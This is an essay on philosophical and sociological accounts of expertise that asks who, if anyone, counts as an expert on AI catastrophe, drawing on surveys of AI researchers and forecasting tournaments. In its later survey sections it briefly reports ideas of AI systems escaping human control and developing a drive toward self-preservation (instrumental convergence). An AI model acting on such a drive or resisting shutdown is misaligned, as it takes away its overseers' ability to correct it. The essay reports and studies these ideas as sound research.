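# What makes someone an expert: social, functional and research-based accounts, and who could count as an expert on AI catastrophe

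## What must an account of expertise explain when nobody's accuracy can be checked?

An expert is a person with unusual knowledge or skill in some field. Patients, judges, ministers and newspaper readers depend on experts for answers they cannot work out themselves. Philosophers and sociologists have long tried to state what experts have that other people lack, but Eder and Brössel report in *Experts*, an entry for a reference work on the theory of knowledge, that no definition is widely accepted.

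In most fields, such as chemistry and history, disagreement about how to define an expert does little harm because the rival definitions pick out nearly the same people. It matters a good deal when the question is whether artificial intelligence will cause a catastrophe, meaning human extinction, permanent loss of human control, or harm on a comparable scale. Machine-learning researchers, company executives, forecasters and philosophers offer widely differing opinions on this question, and none of them can show a record of true beliefs about it, so whether any of them is an expert on it depends on which definition we use.

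### Judgement, skill and domain

A *performative* expert, such as a violinist or a football striker, is very good at doing something. A *cognitive* expert is good at judging and understanding a subject. Grundmann's chapter *Experts* describes cognitive experts as competent producers of judgements. The distinction is rough, because a historian needs know-how to work in an archive, and Watson's *Expertise and Cognition* describes psychological research that traces both sorts of ability to long, specialised practice. But a view about whether AI will cause a catastrophe is a judgement, so the relevant accounts are those of cognitive expertise.

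Expertise also belongs to a *domain*, the range of questions on which a person is an expert, so an achievement in one field may not be evidence of expertise in another. The boundaries of the domain are unclear for AI catastrophe. If the domain is machine learning, a great many people qualify on ordinary evidence such as working systems and published results. But an engineer can know how to train a model without having studied the arguments that such a model might escape its operators' control, and the survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts were in roughly that position. A domain defined by the catastrophe question itself would include those arguments as well as facts about how companies, governments and armies would behave, and no established profession covers all of that.

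### The truth-linked definition

Much of the later literature starts from the definition of a cognitive expert in Goldman's *Experts* (2001). On this definition, an expert in a domain has more true beliefs about it than the vast majority of people, fewer false ones, or both. Because the majority may be hopelessly wrong, the expert must also have a substantial body of true beliefs, and must be able to use them to reach true answers to new questions. This is a *truth-linked account* because it defines expertise by the truth of the expert's beliefs and answers.

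Defining an expert as someone with more true beliefs *or* fewer false ones lets in people who have no beliefs about the subject. In *On What It Takes to Be an Expert*, Croce imagines a herbalist who suspends judgement on everything to do with conventional medical experiments. The herbalist has no false beliefs about a new cancer treatment and so would, absurdly, count as an expert on it. In a 2018 restatement, which Croce quotes, Goldman asked for more true beliefs *and* fewer false ones, but that is too strict. Suppose an oncologist holds 1,000 beliefs about the treatment, 900 of them true, while a typical layperson holds four, two of them true. The oncologist fails the test because she has 100 false beliefs and the layperson has only two. Croce follows earlier critics and drops the clause about false beliefs. Grundmann considers a version that requires the ability to form many beliefs reliably.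 This excludes both the herbalist and a gullible person who believes everything and so has many true beliefs by accident.

The history of science raises a problem for the minimum. Most people would call Copernicus and Newton experts, yet physicists now reject much of what they believed. One reply is that they met the minimum in their own day. Watson objects that the truths of physics have not changed since, so anyone who falls short of the minimum today fell short of it then. Eder and Brössel report that Watson has elsewhere suggested letting the minimum vary with the period. Grundmann makes expertise relative to a time but also keeps an absolute standard, to separate Ptolemy, an expert astronomer of antiquity, from the phrenologist Franz Gall, who was never an expert because the shape of a skull does not reveal personality. A sceptic about AI risk could compare today's forecasters of catastrophe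 to Gall, and someone worried about it could compare them to Ptolemy. Only someone who already knows a good deal about how AI will turn out could use the truth-linked definition to decide which comparison is right.

The definition is still appealing, because people consult experts to get true answers, and this makes sense if experts hold more of the truth than others do. It also makes expertise a fact about a person that popular opinion can't give or take away.

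### How a layperson can tell

What makes someone an expert is a separate question from how other people can tell, since a person who meets Goldman's definition may be entirely unknown and a charlatan may be highly honoured. Most of Goldman's article is about how hard it is to tell. A layperson faces two people who both claim expertise and contradict each other. The layperson has no opinions in the domain worth relying on, and so cannot mark their answers as a teacher would.

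Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that might help: each side's arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals and credentials, signs of interest or bias, and past track records. Several of these are of limited use to a layperson. Usually only an expert can check the premises of a technical argument, so the layperson must judge by who rebuts whom, and a well-coached speaker can appear to do this well. Credentials show that people already regarded as experts approved of the candidate, which helps only if those people really were experts. Interests are easier to see and can matter a great deal. Goldman cites a study of cancer-drug research in which 38 per cent of the studies sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. But both sides in a dispute often have something to gain.

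Counting heads is weaker evidence than it looks, and Goldman uses some elementary probability to show why. Let H be the claim in dispute, and suppose that expert X believes it. Learning that Y believes it too should raise the layperson's confidence further only if

P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) > P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false).

Suppose X is four times as likely to believe H if it is true as if it is false. A layperson who starts at even odds and learns that X believes H should become 80 per cent confident in it. If Y is a devoted follower who believes whatever X believes, both sides of the inequality equal 1, and the layperson should stay at 80 per cent however many such followers agree. If Y is as reliable as X and came to the same view independently, the odds rise to sixteen to one, or about 94 per cent. This condition matters for opinion about AI.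 Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) warn in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, that forecasting communities and AI laboratories share social networks and incentives, which can lead to correlated errors.

That leaves track records, which Goldman thinks may be the layperson's best evidence. But someone who can't answer the questions seems unable to judge whether an expert's answers are right. Goldman's solution is that some answers become easy to check later. In 2000, ordinary people could only guess whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. If a person's predictions of this kind keep turning out right, a layperson can infer that the person has some special way of knowing, without learning any astronomy. Laypeople can judge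 a mechanic in the same way, by whether the repairs work.

### No outcomes to score

Judging people by their track records requires predictions with known outcomes, preferably many of them, and there are none for AI catastrophe. No such event has happened, so nobody has yet been right in predicting one. Its absence so far is only weak evidence against people who expect it later. If the catastrophe were extinction, no layperson would be left to check who had been right. Many of the opinions are also probabilities, and neither a catastrophe nor its absence would refute someone who had put the chance at 10 per cent. Testing a probability requires many similar forecasts with known results.

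Sarma and colleagues describe the same obstacle for a related question, the arrival of artificial general intelligence, which they define roughly as AI that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. They treat its arrival as a one-time event that has not occurred, so nobody can score forecasters on it. They also cite an analysis of 95 predictions about AI timelines, in which expert forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts or from past forecasts that had failed.

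One remedy is to score people on nearer questions and trust the most accurate on the distant one, but in a 2022 tournament, accuracy on the nearer questions had almost no relation to how high or low participants put the long-term risks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes the two groups who took part: specialists in fields relevant to existential risk, and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term prediction. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) scores the 38 of 172 questions whose answers were known three years later. It reports that superforecasters and specialists working within their own fields were almost equally accurate, and that both underestimated AI progress. For example, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International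 Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a probability of 2.3 per cent and specialists 8.6 per cent.

So far, a layperson could not decide which view of the risk to adopt by identifying the best short-range forecasters. Near-term skill might still prove informative, since thirty-eight questions is a small set, some of them concerned energy or weapons, and the next batch of answers is due in 2030. According to Sarma and colleagues, there is also no empirical basis for weighing knowledge of AI against skill at forecasting.

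When predictions can't be checked against outcomes, expertise may fail to develop, as well as being hard to identify. Bach's defence of the expertise of philosophers, *Why the Empirical Study of Non-Philosophical Expertise Does Not Undermine the Status...*, summarises research in which experts outperform novices at meteorology, livestock judging and chess, but generally not at clinical psychiatry or long-term political forecasting. The usual explanation is that trainees in the first three fields learn directly whether they were right. Nobody has had that kind of feedback on a prediction of AI catastrophe, so if this explanation is right, there may be no experts on that prediction for even the best methods to identify.

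Croce reports that Goldman answers worries of this sort by saying that a fact can exist even when people struggle to discover it. Someone alive today may therefore hold mostly true beliefs about AI catastrophe, and so be an expert under the definition, even though nobody can tell who it is. Goldman also allows a weaker sense of the word. He separates a field's primary questions, which its researchers chiefly want to answer, from secondary questions about the existing evidence and arguments and what prominent researchers think of them. An expert in the strong sense has extensive true beliefs about both, but command of the secondary questions is enough for the weak sense. People can already be experts on AI catastrophe in the weak sense, and others who know the literature can examine them on it. But two such experts can disagree completely about whether a catastrophe will come, and their expertise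 in this sense gives a layperson no reason to side with either.

### What experts do, and what they need in order to do it

Some recent writers start from the role that experts play in a community. Croce divides such an account into a *functional definition*, which states what experts do for the community, and a *possession condition*, which states what a person must know, understand or be like to do it. For comparison, a lifeguard's function is to rescue swimmers, which requires swimming well, among other things.

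A stock of true beliefs is only one candidate for the possession condition. Grundmann describes Max, who cannot do advanced mathematics but has a world-famous mathematician as a friend. The friend immediately answers any question, so Max can acquire as many true mathematical beliefs as he likes, but he is still not an expert in mathematics. Croce would require understanding of the domain, which nobody gets merely by being told things. Grundmann develops an alternative that requires superior evidence and skill in reasoning from it. Other specialists can examine a person's understanding or handling of evidence before any outcome is known, but they cannot yet check whether a forecast about 2100 is true.

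Three accounts compete with the simple truth-linked account. On the *social account*, being recognized or trusted by some group is part of what makes someone an expert. On the *novice-oriented account*, an expert is someone who can help laypeople with questions they could not settle alone. On the *research-oriented account*, an expert is someone who can contribute to the progress of a domain.

An account of expertise has to meet three demands to be useful on AI catastrophe. First, it should pick out the right people. Nobody agrees who the experts on this subject are, so we have to test the account on cases where most people do agree. An unrecognised genius should count as an expert, but a charlatan and Max should not. Second, it should give outsiders a reason to listen to experts, because a title that carries no information about the quality of someone's judgement doesn't help anyone decide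 what to believe. Third, people must be able to apply it before the outcome is known, since that is when governments and companies have to decide what to do about AI.

The truth-linked definition gives a good reason to listen to experts, but it cannot be used to identify them before their accuracy can be checked. A rival definition can easily have the opposite problem. Anyone can look up a reputation today, for example, but reputation may have little to do with truth, which is what made experts worth consulting. Definitions based on helping or on research do not automatically avoid these problems either. If helping a layperson means giving true answers, nobody can confirm that an expert has helped until somebody can check the answers.

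## Is an expert whoever is recognised as one?

If recognition were what made people experts, we could find the experts on AI catastrophe by looking at whom governments consult and journalists quote. The worry is that governments and journalists might pick the wrong people, and much of the debate about social accounts is over whether they allow for such a mistake.

Goldman separates two senses of "expert". An *objective* expert has the knowledge or ability that expertise requires, whether or not anyone has noticed. A *reputational* expert is someone whom people widely take to be an objective expert, rightly or wrongly. The objective sense is more basic, because a reputation for expertise is a reputation for having that knowledge or ability. *Towards a Balanced Account of Expertise* (Quast 2018) contrasts this view with social accounts that treat recognition as more basic.

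Ordinary speech partly supports these writers. Quast imagines a CV which says that someone "worked for four years as an expert for gender equality" at the United Nations. That person presumably knew as much about gender equality the day after the contract ended as the day before, so "expert" seems to be the name of a job. We can also complain, without contradicting ourselves, that none of the experts on a panel was competent. Goldman could reply that people had mistaken the panellists for objective experts, but nobody need have made any mistake about the person at the United Nations.

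### Experts as people whom others select

Quast quotes a 1997 text in which Agnew, Ford and Hayes treat "expert" as "a role that some are selected to play". Their minimum criterion is that at least one reasonably large group considers the person an expert, whether because of the person's knowledge or for other reasons. On this view, experts are united more by having such a group than by a rare mental ability or by knowing more truths than other people. Quast also quotes Ben Martin, who in 1973 called expertness a "badge" that only a client can confer.

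The view that an expert is whoever is recognised as one is more plausible than it may sound, particularly at the edge of a science. In *The Problem of Expertise in Knowledge Societies* (2016), the sociologist Reiner Grundmann (not the philosopher Grundmann discussed above) recalls Harry Collins's early work on physicists searching for gravitational waves. Collins argued that when researchers disagree over a new experiment, they have no independent standard for judging which of them are competent. Social standing among the scientists closest to the problem decides whose judgement is accepted. AI catastrophe looks like an extreme case, because there is not even an experiment to argue over. If recognition is all that anyone can find there, perhaps it is a mistake to look for anything more that makes someone an expert.

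Recognition also comes in several forms. *What is the Problem with Experts?* (Turner, 2001) discusses a kind of authority that ultimately rests with the public, who accept or reject what experts claim, and notes that many claims to expertise are not accepted. Tim Hayward, in a summary taken from Origgi, lists five kinds of expert that Turner distinguishes by their audiences. Nearly everyone regards physicists and doctors as experts. Consultants and self-help writers are experts to the people who choose to follow them, and a sect's theologians are experts only to its members. Think-tank staff address the general public, but interested parties pay them because they want the public to accept certain opinions. The fifth kind, whose audience is a bureaucracy, appoint themselves the experts on an administrative question and then carry out their own solutions.

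A list of qualifications would miss some of these differences. Two economists may have the same doctorate, but one may depend on the approval of other economists and the other on a donor. According to *Preface to a Symposium on Roger Koppl’s Expert Failure* (2019), the economist Roger Koppl defines experts as people whom others pay for their expert opinions.

Reiner Grundmann's own account is *relational*. He argues that expertise is something a person delivers at the request of someone else, usually someone who has to make a decision. Experts interpret a situation for their clients and set priorities for action. Clients judge them, and other specialists need not. A scientist who produces new knowledge therefore becomes an expert only by advising somebody. Doctors, by contrast, are experts even though they mostly apply knowledge that other people produced.

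The reason for defining expertise this way is that decisions cannot wait for science to finish. Grundmann quotes the sociologist Émile Durkheim's remark that "Life cannot wait", and concludes that knowledge used for action can only be good enough, and that decision-makers and their advisers judge what is enough. This fits AI catastrophe fairly well, since governments already ask people for advice about it. On the relational account, those people are experts now, whatever happens later. Grundmann contrasts this with a "realist" theory, later adopted by Collins, which holds that an expert is still an expert even if no client ever acknowledges their expertise.

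### Trust and vaccines for children

Giubilini, Gur-Arie and Jamrozik (2023), in *Expertise, disagreement, and trust in vaccine science and policy*, reach a similar view from a case in which official advisers disagreed. In September 2021 the Joint Committee on Vaccination and Immunisation, which advises the British government, declined to recommend COVID-19 vaccines for healthy children aged 12 to 15. It cited an association with myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, and considerable uncertainty about the size of the harm. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention were recommending the vaccine for the same age group. A few days later the British government went ahead with vaccination, partly in the hope of avoiding disruption to schooling.

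Goldman's five kinds of evidence were little help to a parent. Both bodies had similar credentials and records, and few parents could assess the statistics. Going by the majority view was not much more reliable, since career incentives and political polarisation can produce a majority. Yet people regarded both bodies as experts before anyone knew which was right.

Giubilini and colleagues use this to argue against defining experts by the truth of their beliefs. To apply such a definition, they say, one would already have to know the truth. That may be impossible for anyone, and it is especially unlikely for laypeople, who would no longer need experts if they did know it. We have to trust experts first and check later, if ever. Giubilini and colleagues conclude that on matters affecting the public's interests, "One cannot be that type of expert without being trusted as an expert." Such experts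 need both approval by other specialists, which they call *internal legitimization*, and *external legitimization*, which is largely a matter of public trust.

If this argument works, it applies directly to AI catastrophe, which affects everyone's interests and about which nobody is in a position to know the truth. But it seems to me to confuse the two questions that Goldman kept apart. Laypeople can't use truth as a test because they can't see who has it, but having the truth may still be what makes someone an expert. Similarly, one of two patients can have a rare disease even if a doctor can't tell which.

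### Nobody could distrust an expert

Watson (2025), in *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, begins a reply to Giubilini and colleagues by taking literally their claim that trust is necessary for expertise. They warn that a lack of trust in public health experts can be particularly serious, but if the claim is true, no such lack is possible. Suppose the people of a town stop trusting their chief epidemiologist. On the literal reading, she is no longer an expert, so they are not distrusting an expert, and they have no more reason to listen to her than to anyone else. The account was supposed to explain why public distrust matters, but on this reading the public makes no mistake in distrusting her.

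Watson next asks how many people must trust someone before that person is an expert. Giubilini and colleagues give no number. This alone would not refute their account, since some men are bald even though nobody can say how many hairs a man must lose to be bald. But the exact boundary matters more here than it does for baldness, because it would determine whose advice parents have reason to follow. It is hard to believe that the advice gets better when the share of people who trust the adviser rises from 49 to 51 per cent.

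Rival groups pose a worse problem. Watson asks whether creationist and Darwinist scholars would both be authoritative, despite contradicting each other, if large parts of the population trusted them equally. A defender of the recognition view could avoid the contradiction by saying that each is an expert *for* the people who trust them, as a theologian may be an expert only for a sect. Agnew, Ford and Hayes seem to allow this, since they require recognition by only one sizeable group. But being told that each side has its own experts does not help someone outside both groups find out how species arose. A government minister would be in the same position if one community revered a forecaster who expected an AI catastrophe and another revered one who dismissed the idea.

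### Geniuses and charlatans

The same problem arises in individual cases. Miranda Vilchis (2025), in *Expertise Explained*, gives the example of Alfred Wegener, who proposed in the early twentieth century that the continents had once formed a single landmass and then moved apart. Geologists mocked him, partly because he was not a geologist. About twenty years after his death, studies of ancient magnetism in rocks supported his theory. Miranda Vilchis concludes that Wegener had been an expert on continental drift even though he lacked the reputation of one.

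Being right about continental drift isn't quite enough to show that Wegener was an expert, because a crank can make a lucky guess. But Wegener also had evidence, such as the fit between the continental shelves of Africa and South America, and that counts in his favour. A defender of the social account might answer that Wegener is an expert because *we* now recognise him. But that would mean he became an expert on continental drift decades after he died, which is implausible.

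Miranda Vilchis uses Andrew Wakefield as the opposite case. Wakefield, a physician with full medical credentials, published fraudulent research in *The Lancet* linking vaccines to autism, and for a time other doctors accepted him as an expert. When the fraud came out, people concluded that he had fooled them and had never been an expert on vaccines and autism, rather than that he had been one until then. What they found out is hard to describe if being an expert is only a matter of being recognised as one.

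Quast's imaginary charlatan, Kobe, is a harder case because his customers have no complaint. He has an excellent reputation for translating Swahili into English, and the translations he delivers are always brilliant. But he can't translate. He secretly passes the work to freelancers and sells it as his own. Kobe has the role, the clients and the track record, so he counts as an expert translator on any account based only on the role. One could reply that he is skilled at running a network of translators. That is true, but his reputation is for translating. Kobe resembles Max, who gets all his mathematical answers from a famous friend, and most people will say that both only have access to an expert.

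The critics still have to explain why expertise seems to depend on who else is around. Miranda Vilchis describes a high-school student from Beijing who would be an expert in Chinese calligraphy in Europe but not at home. Quast makes the same point about German speakers on holiday in France. Both cases can be explained without recognition. An expert has to be better than some comparison group, and the group changes when the person travels. Similarly, a woman may be tall in one country and short in another, whether or not anyone looks at her. Miranda Vilchis calls expertise an "objective relational property" for this reason.

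Miranda Vilchis also applies the social account to its own supporters, arguing that if recognition makes someone an expert, people who reject the account can stop its defenders from being experts on expertise by not recognising them, and we need not believe what those defenders say. This conclusion is hasty, because an argument can be sound even if the person giving it is not an expert, and sociologists do not usually ask readers to accept the account on their authority.

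### Recognised as what?

A more serious objection to Agnew, Ford and Hayes's account is that it is circular. They require that a group *consider* someone an expert. If an expert is just someone whom a group considers an expert, the group believes only that some group considers the person an expert, and so on without end. No one ever believes anything about what the person can do. Goldman's version avoids this, because on his view the group believes that the person has unusual knowledge, and that belief may be false.

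A defender of the social account can stop the regress by describing the group's attitude without the word "expert", for example by saying that people pay for the person's opinions, follow the person's advice, or appoint the person to a post. But people also pay astrologers and follow the advice of charming relatives, who would then count as experts too. The natural way to exclude them is to require that people follow the advice *because they think the adviser knows*, which brings back the objective notion that the account was meant to replace.

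In *Are experts right or are they members of expert groups?*, Collins (2018) gives a social account that avoids the circularity by leaving recognition out of the definition. He defines an expert as someone who has absorbed the unwritten knowledge of a specialist community by spending long enough among its members. This can be tested. Collins, who is not a physicist, had studied gravitational wave researchers since 1972, and he and a physicist once answered technical questions from another specialist in the field. A panel of such specialists then tried to tell whose answers were whose, and Collins did better than the physicist. Somebody like Kobe would fail such a test.

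But Collins deliberately sets truth aside, so that astrologers are experts in astrology and alchemists were experts in alchemy. He wants to explain why scientists believe what they do, and he argues that saying they believe something because it is true only tells us that the person giving the explanation believes it too. Setting truth aside is sensible for a sociologist but less useful to somebody deciding whether to act on an astrologer's advice. People who have spent years among researchers who discuss AI catastrophe could pass as members of that group, and they are experts in Collins's sense. But passing would not show whether the group's field is more like astronomy or astrology.

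### Features that warrant trust

Giubilini and colleagues also offer a definition that answers the question better: expertise is possession of "any set of epistemic features that warrant trusting someone as an expert". On this definition, expertise depends on whether trust is warranted, not on whether people give it. Wegener had features that warranted trust even though few people trusted him, and Wakefield's research did not warrant the trust it received. Two groups of scholars may be trusted equally without deserving it equally, and the town can be wrong to distrust its epidemiologist.

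Each of these gains comes from giving up the claim that nobody can be an expert without public trust. Whether someone's training, evidence or methods warrant trust does not depend on how many people trust them. Watson makes this point in a charitable reading of the paper. On that reading, expertise is objective again, because knowledge, skill and moral character exist whether or not the public perceives them.

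People need evidence before they have reason to trust an expert, but that doesn't make expertise depend on recognition. Watson mentions a neighbour who is a physician and makes casual medical remarks at a barbecue. Guests who don't know the neighbour's profession lack information, so they have no particular reason to defer, but their approval would not make the neighbour a physician. The definition also ends with the words "as an expert", so it still needs an account of what an expert is. Giubilini and colleagues describe expert authority as being trusted to provide reliable information. Once we ask which features make information reliable, we are asking what objective expertise consists in.

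Watson also argues that public perception does not matter to expert *authority*, as distinct from expertise. If the American agency had been humble, honest and transparent and the British committee had been none of these things, that would not have shown which was right about the vaccine. The public, like other specialists, should have suspended judgement on the vaccine's safety, and could not have settled the disagreement by turning to a group of anti-vaccine campaigners. Watson gives the historical example of physicians who believed that bad air from decaying matter caused disease. If a modern reader found their manuscripts more humble and honest than the writings of those who blamed germs, that would be no reason to accept their theory.

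Watson thinks the trust that matters is mostly among specialists, who rely on one another's results because no one can repeat every experiment. Watson also doubts that openness would reliably win public trust. When hackers released emails from climate scientists at the University of East Anglia, many readers mistook normal scientific practice for misconduct. British consumers gave fairly reasonable estimates of the safety of a genetically modified food, but their confidence fell sharply when they heard that the government was satisfied with it. I find this part of the reply less damaging, because Giubilini and colleagues mainly ask what would make experts deserve trust, and people may distrust someone who deserves it. But the examples do count against using public trust to measure whether experts deserve it.

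### From trustworthy people to trustworthy institutions

Popa (2025), in *Handling Disagreement in Vaccine Research*, shares much of the concern about trust but takes no side on whether trustworthiness belongs in the definition of an expert. Doctors who assist in torture have medical knowledge and recognised qualifications, but the public would rightly not trust them. One can conclude that they are not experts. Popa points out that one can instead apply the moral requirement to the relation between scientists and the public, in which case these doctors may be experts whom nobody should trust.

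Popa then turns from individuals' virtues to institutions' conduct, citing evidence that vaccine hesitancy is more strongly linked to distrust of institutions than to distrust of individuals. People who are told honestly that researchers disagree may still want to know how the disagreement will be settled. Popa sets two conditions for settling it fairly. The institution must consider input from all relevant members of the scientific community, including dissenters and people in less prestigious disciplines, and it must seek solutions that adequately meet the public's needs and interests. The first condition does not require including people who fabricate data, as Wakefield did, or who raise doubts only to delay action, as the tobacco industry did.

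This has one clear advantage for AI catastrophe, because outsiders can find out now, without waiting for the outcome, whether a body that assesses the risk heard from dissenters and who funded it. But Popa's first condition assumes we already know who the relevant members of the community are. For vaccines the answer is fairly settled and includes immunologists, epidemiologists and some others. For AI catastrophe, this is close to the original question of who counts as an expert, and an institution could follow a fair procedure even if nobody involved knew very much about the subject.

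Watson suggests that laypeople can form relationships of trust with experts in neighbouring fields, who can judge some of what the specialists say. Nurses and doctors of different specialties do something a little like this in hospitals when they catch one another's mistakes. Watson concedes that few fields have as many checks as medicine, and that a layperson with no suitable contact may have to suspend judgement. The proposal is similarly difficult to apply to AI catastrophe, because it is not obvious which fields count as neighbouring, or whether their members can judge the central arguments any better than an attentive outsider.

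### What recognition can explain

Studying recognition is still worthwhile. *Why should I listen to you?* describes a "negotiation of expert status" that affects matters as small as the choice of a physician and as large as government policy on global warming. People often decide whom to listen to rather than what to do, and the process can reinforce itself. A social account can explain why this happens and who benefits. Turner's categories help explain why a think tank with a generous donor may reach a wide public, and Reiner Grundmann observes that clients sometimes ask scientists for advice only loosely related to the scientists' research because a scientist's name lends a decision prestige. A truth-linked definition explains little of this, since people with equally good knowledge can have very unequal audiences.

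Recognition can also be evidence of objective expertise, when the people who grant it are able to judge. Watson's *Expertise and Society* notes that the fastest runner finishes first even if people invented the units used to time the race. University examiners rely on something similar when they award degrees, as do courts that ask whether specialists generally accept a method. If a government invites the head of an AI company to advise it on catastrophe and ignores an unknown critic, a social account may explain the invitation well. But the invitation is evidence that the company head understands the danger better than the critic only if the officials had some way to judge that.

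## Who has been recognised as an expert on AI catastrophe, and by what rule?

In May 2014 four scientists warned in a British newspaper that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be humanity's worst mistake. They included the physicists Stephen Hawking and Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, according to a University of Nottingham blog post. Russell had co-written a well-known AI textbook, but Hawking was the most famous of the four. The same year, the entrepreneur Elon Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat" (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026).

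Galanos (2019), in *Exploring expanding expertise*, traces how such warnings in the press between 2014 and 2018 influenced policy documents in the EU, the UK and the US. Galanos calls the people who made them "expanding experts". They were undoubted experts in other fields, and their prestige got them heard on AI, which they may have known little about. In effect, they were selected for eminence in another field, though nobody wrote this rule down. In *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, Galanos names Hawking and Musk as people who shaped policy debate with little or no knowledge of AI programming.

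The warnings seem to have changed public opinion as well. *The role of experts in the public perception of risk* (2020) examined Twitter data from 2007 to 2018 and found that people came to associate AI with existential risk after late 2014. It attributes this to experts taking public positions, since no disaster had occurred. Galanos complains that experts were largely absent from the debate. If the two studies are referring to many of the same people, the 2020 paper uses "expert" in the reputational sense and Galanos uses it in the objective sense.

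Galanos recommends bringing AI experts into policymaking. The criticism of celebrity is fair, but programmers are not necessarily the right replacement, because the risk also depends on how institutions would respond to a dangerous system. In Marginal Revolution's *Who are the real AI experts?*, the economist Tyler Cowen suggests looking at national security specialists, who study how destructive acts spread through a society, and observes that few have resigned to sound the alarm about AI. Their silence is weak evidence, since they may never have examined the question. Cowen also argues that people's views on AI risk mostly come from prior assumptions, such as how robust they think decentralised societies are, and it is unclear who would be an expert on those.

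### The Statement on AI Risk

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an organisation in San Francisco, invited people to sign a one-sentence statement that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) describes the signatories as over 350 "AI experts and public figures". Bareis and colleagues list some notable signatories of this statement and of an earlier letter calling for a pause in AI training, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI.

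Many of these people had far better technical credentials than Hawking or Musk. But agreeing with the statement was the condition for being on the list, so the list doesn't show how many equally qualified people refused to sign, or would have refused if asked. It can show that some people who know about AI are concerned about extinction, but not what most specialists think, or how likely any signatory thought extinction was, since someone who put the chance at 1 per cent could reasonably have signed.

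In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the warning to the European Parliament. Bareis and colleagues criticise this influence, and how much of the debate takes place in blogs, books and commentaries. They therefore limited their own review to articles from two large academic databases, which they expected to be better argued. They found many of the claims in the resulting 81 peer-reviewed papers bold and unsubstantiated. Some of the papers described the danger as machines becoming conscious. If this assessment is right, peer review has not reliably kept out unsubstantiated claims on this subject either.

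### Experts by publication

Surveys avoid the main defect of a petition, because the organisers choose whom to ask before they know the answers. Such surveys go back at least to the early 1970s, when the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI. About half of those who answered a question on an eventual "takeover" by intelligent machines thought the risk negligible, and most of the others thought it substantial.

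Grace, Stewart and colleagues ran the largest such survey in October 2023 and reported it in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They counted as an expert anyone who had published in 2022 at one of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. They emailed about 18,500 working addresses, offered $50 for a reply and kept the invitation vague to avoid attracting people with strong views on risk. They received 2,778 replies (15 per cent).

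Different respondents saw different versions of the question about extinction. One version asked for the probability that AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 per cent, but a minority gave very large numbers, which raised the mean to 16.2 per cent. Someone quoting "the expert view" could therefore cite either figure from the same survey.

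Another version asked about the same outcome when caused by humans' inability to control AI systems, and the answers had a median of 10 per cent and a mean of 19.4 per cent. But losing control is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so the second probability should not be higher than the first. Grace and colleagues found a similar inconsistency in forecasts of dates. Their respondents' combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but did not reach 50 per cent for full automation of every occupation until 2116, even though an occupation is roughly a collection of tasks.

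Grace and colleagues take such effects as evidence against the accuracy of the forecasts. They describe their respondents as experts in AI research with no known unusual skill at forecasting. They still think these researchers are among the people best placed to make an educated guess, because the respondents know the technology and have watched it develop. That seems reasonable for questions about what AI will be able to do. It is less clear for extinction, which also depends on matters that researchers need not understand to publish at a machine-learning conference.

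Field's 2025 survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested how much such people know about the arguments. Its entry rule was looser, requiring either a year of professional experience in machine learning or one peer-reviewed paper. Field emailed 1,090 people and 111 replied, about two-thirds of them academics. Nearly all knew logistic regression, a basic statistical method, but 63 per cent had never heard of *instrumental convergence* or knew only the name. Many arguments for catastrophe depend on this idea, which is that agents with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. The figure was 58 per cent for *scalable oversight*, methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors.

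The respondents' opinions formed two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool, and tended to believe that we can switch off a misbehaving system and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. The other saw future AI as an uncontrollable agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself. The first group knew less about the safety literature, and Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with it.

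The evidence for that explanation is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated was 0.23, so one accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in the other. Worry could also lead people to read about safety, rather than the reverse. Field had respondents read a short passage, in some cases a summary of the danger by Stuart Russell, and their opinions hardly changed. A few minutes' reading is a limited test, but the result does not support the idea that sceptics would change their minds if they knew the arguments.

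The survey also shows how recruitment can affect a result. Asked to rate from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. But only about ten safety researchers took part, and most came from an AI safety fellowship that also funded the study. People who think the danger is overstated are unlikely to apply for such a fellowship.

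### Specialists beside forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament selected participants by two rules. Superforecasters, who made up about half of the participants, qualified through their forecasting records. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the specialists as typically people who worked on the relevant risks in university departments, research laboratories or think tanks. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them with others of their own type, and often spent dozens of hours doing so.

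The two groups disagreed widely about the main risks to humanity. In 2023 the organisers ran a follow-up with eleven people who were sceptical about AI risk and eleven who were concerned. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, but because the organisers had picked people for their disagreement, we can't infer what share of all superforecasters were sceptical. The result still suggests that a government choosing its advisers by forecasting record would have heard a more reassuring view than one choosing them by affiliation. That government would have had little reason to think the reassuring view more accurate, since the two groups did about equally well on the near-term questions.

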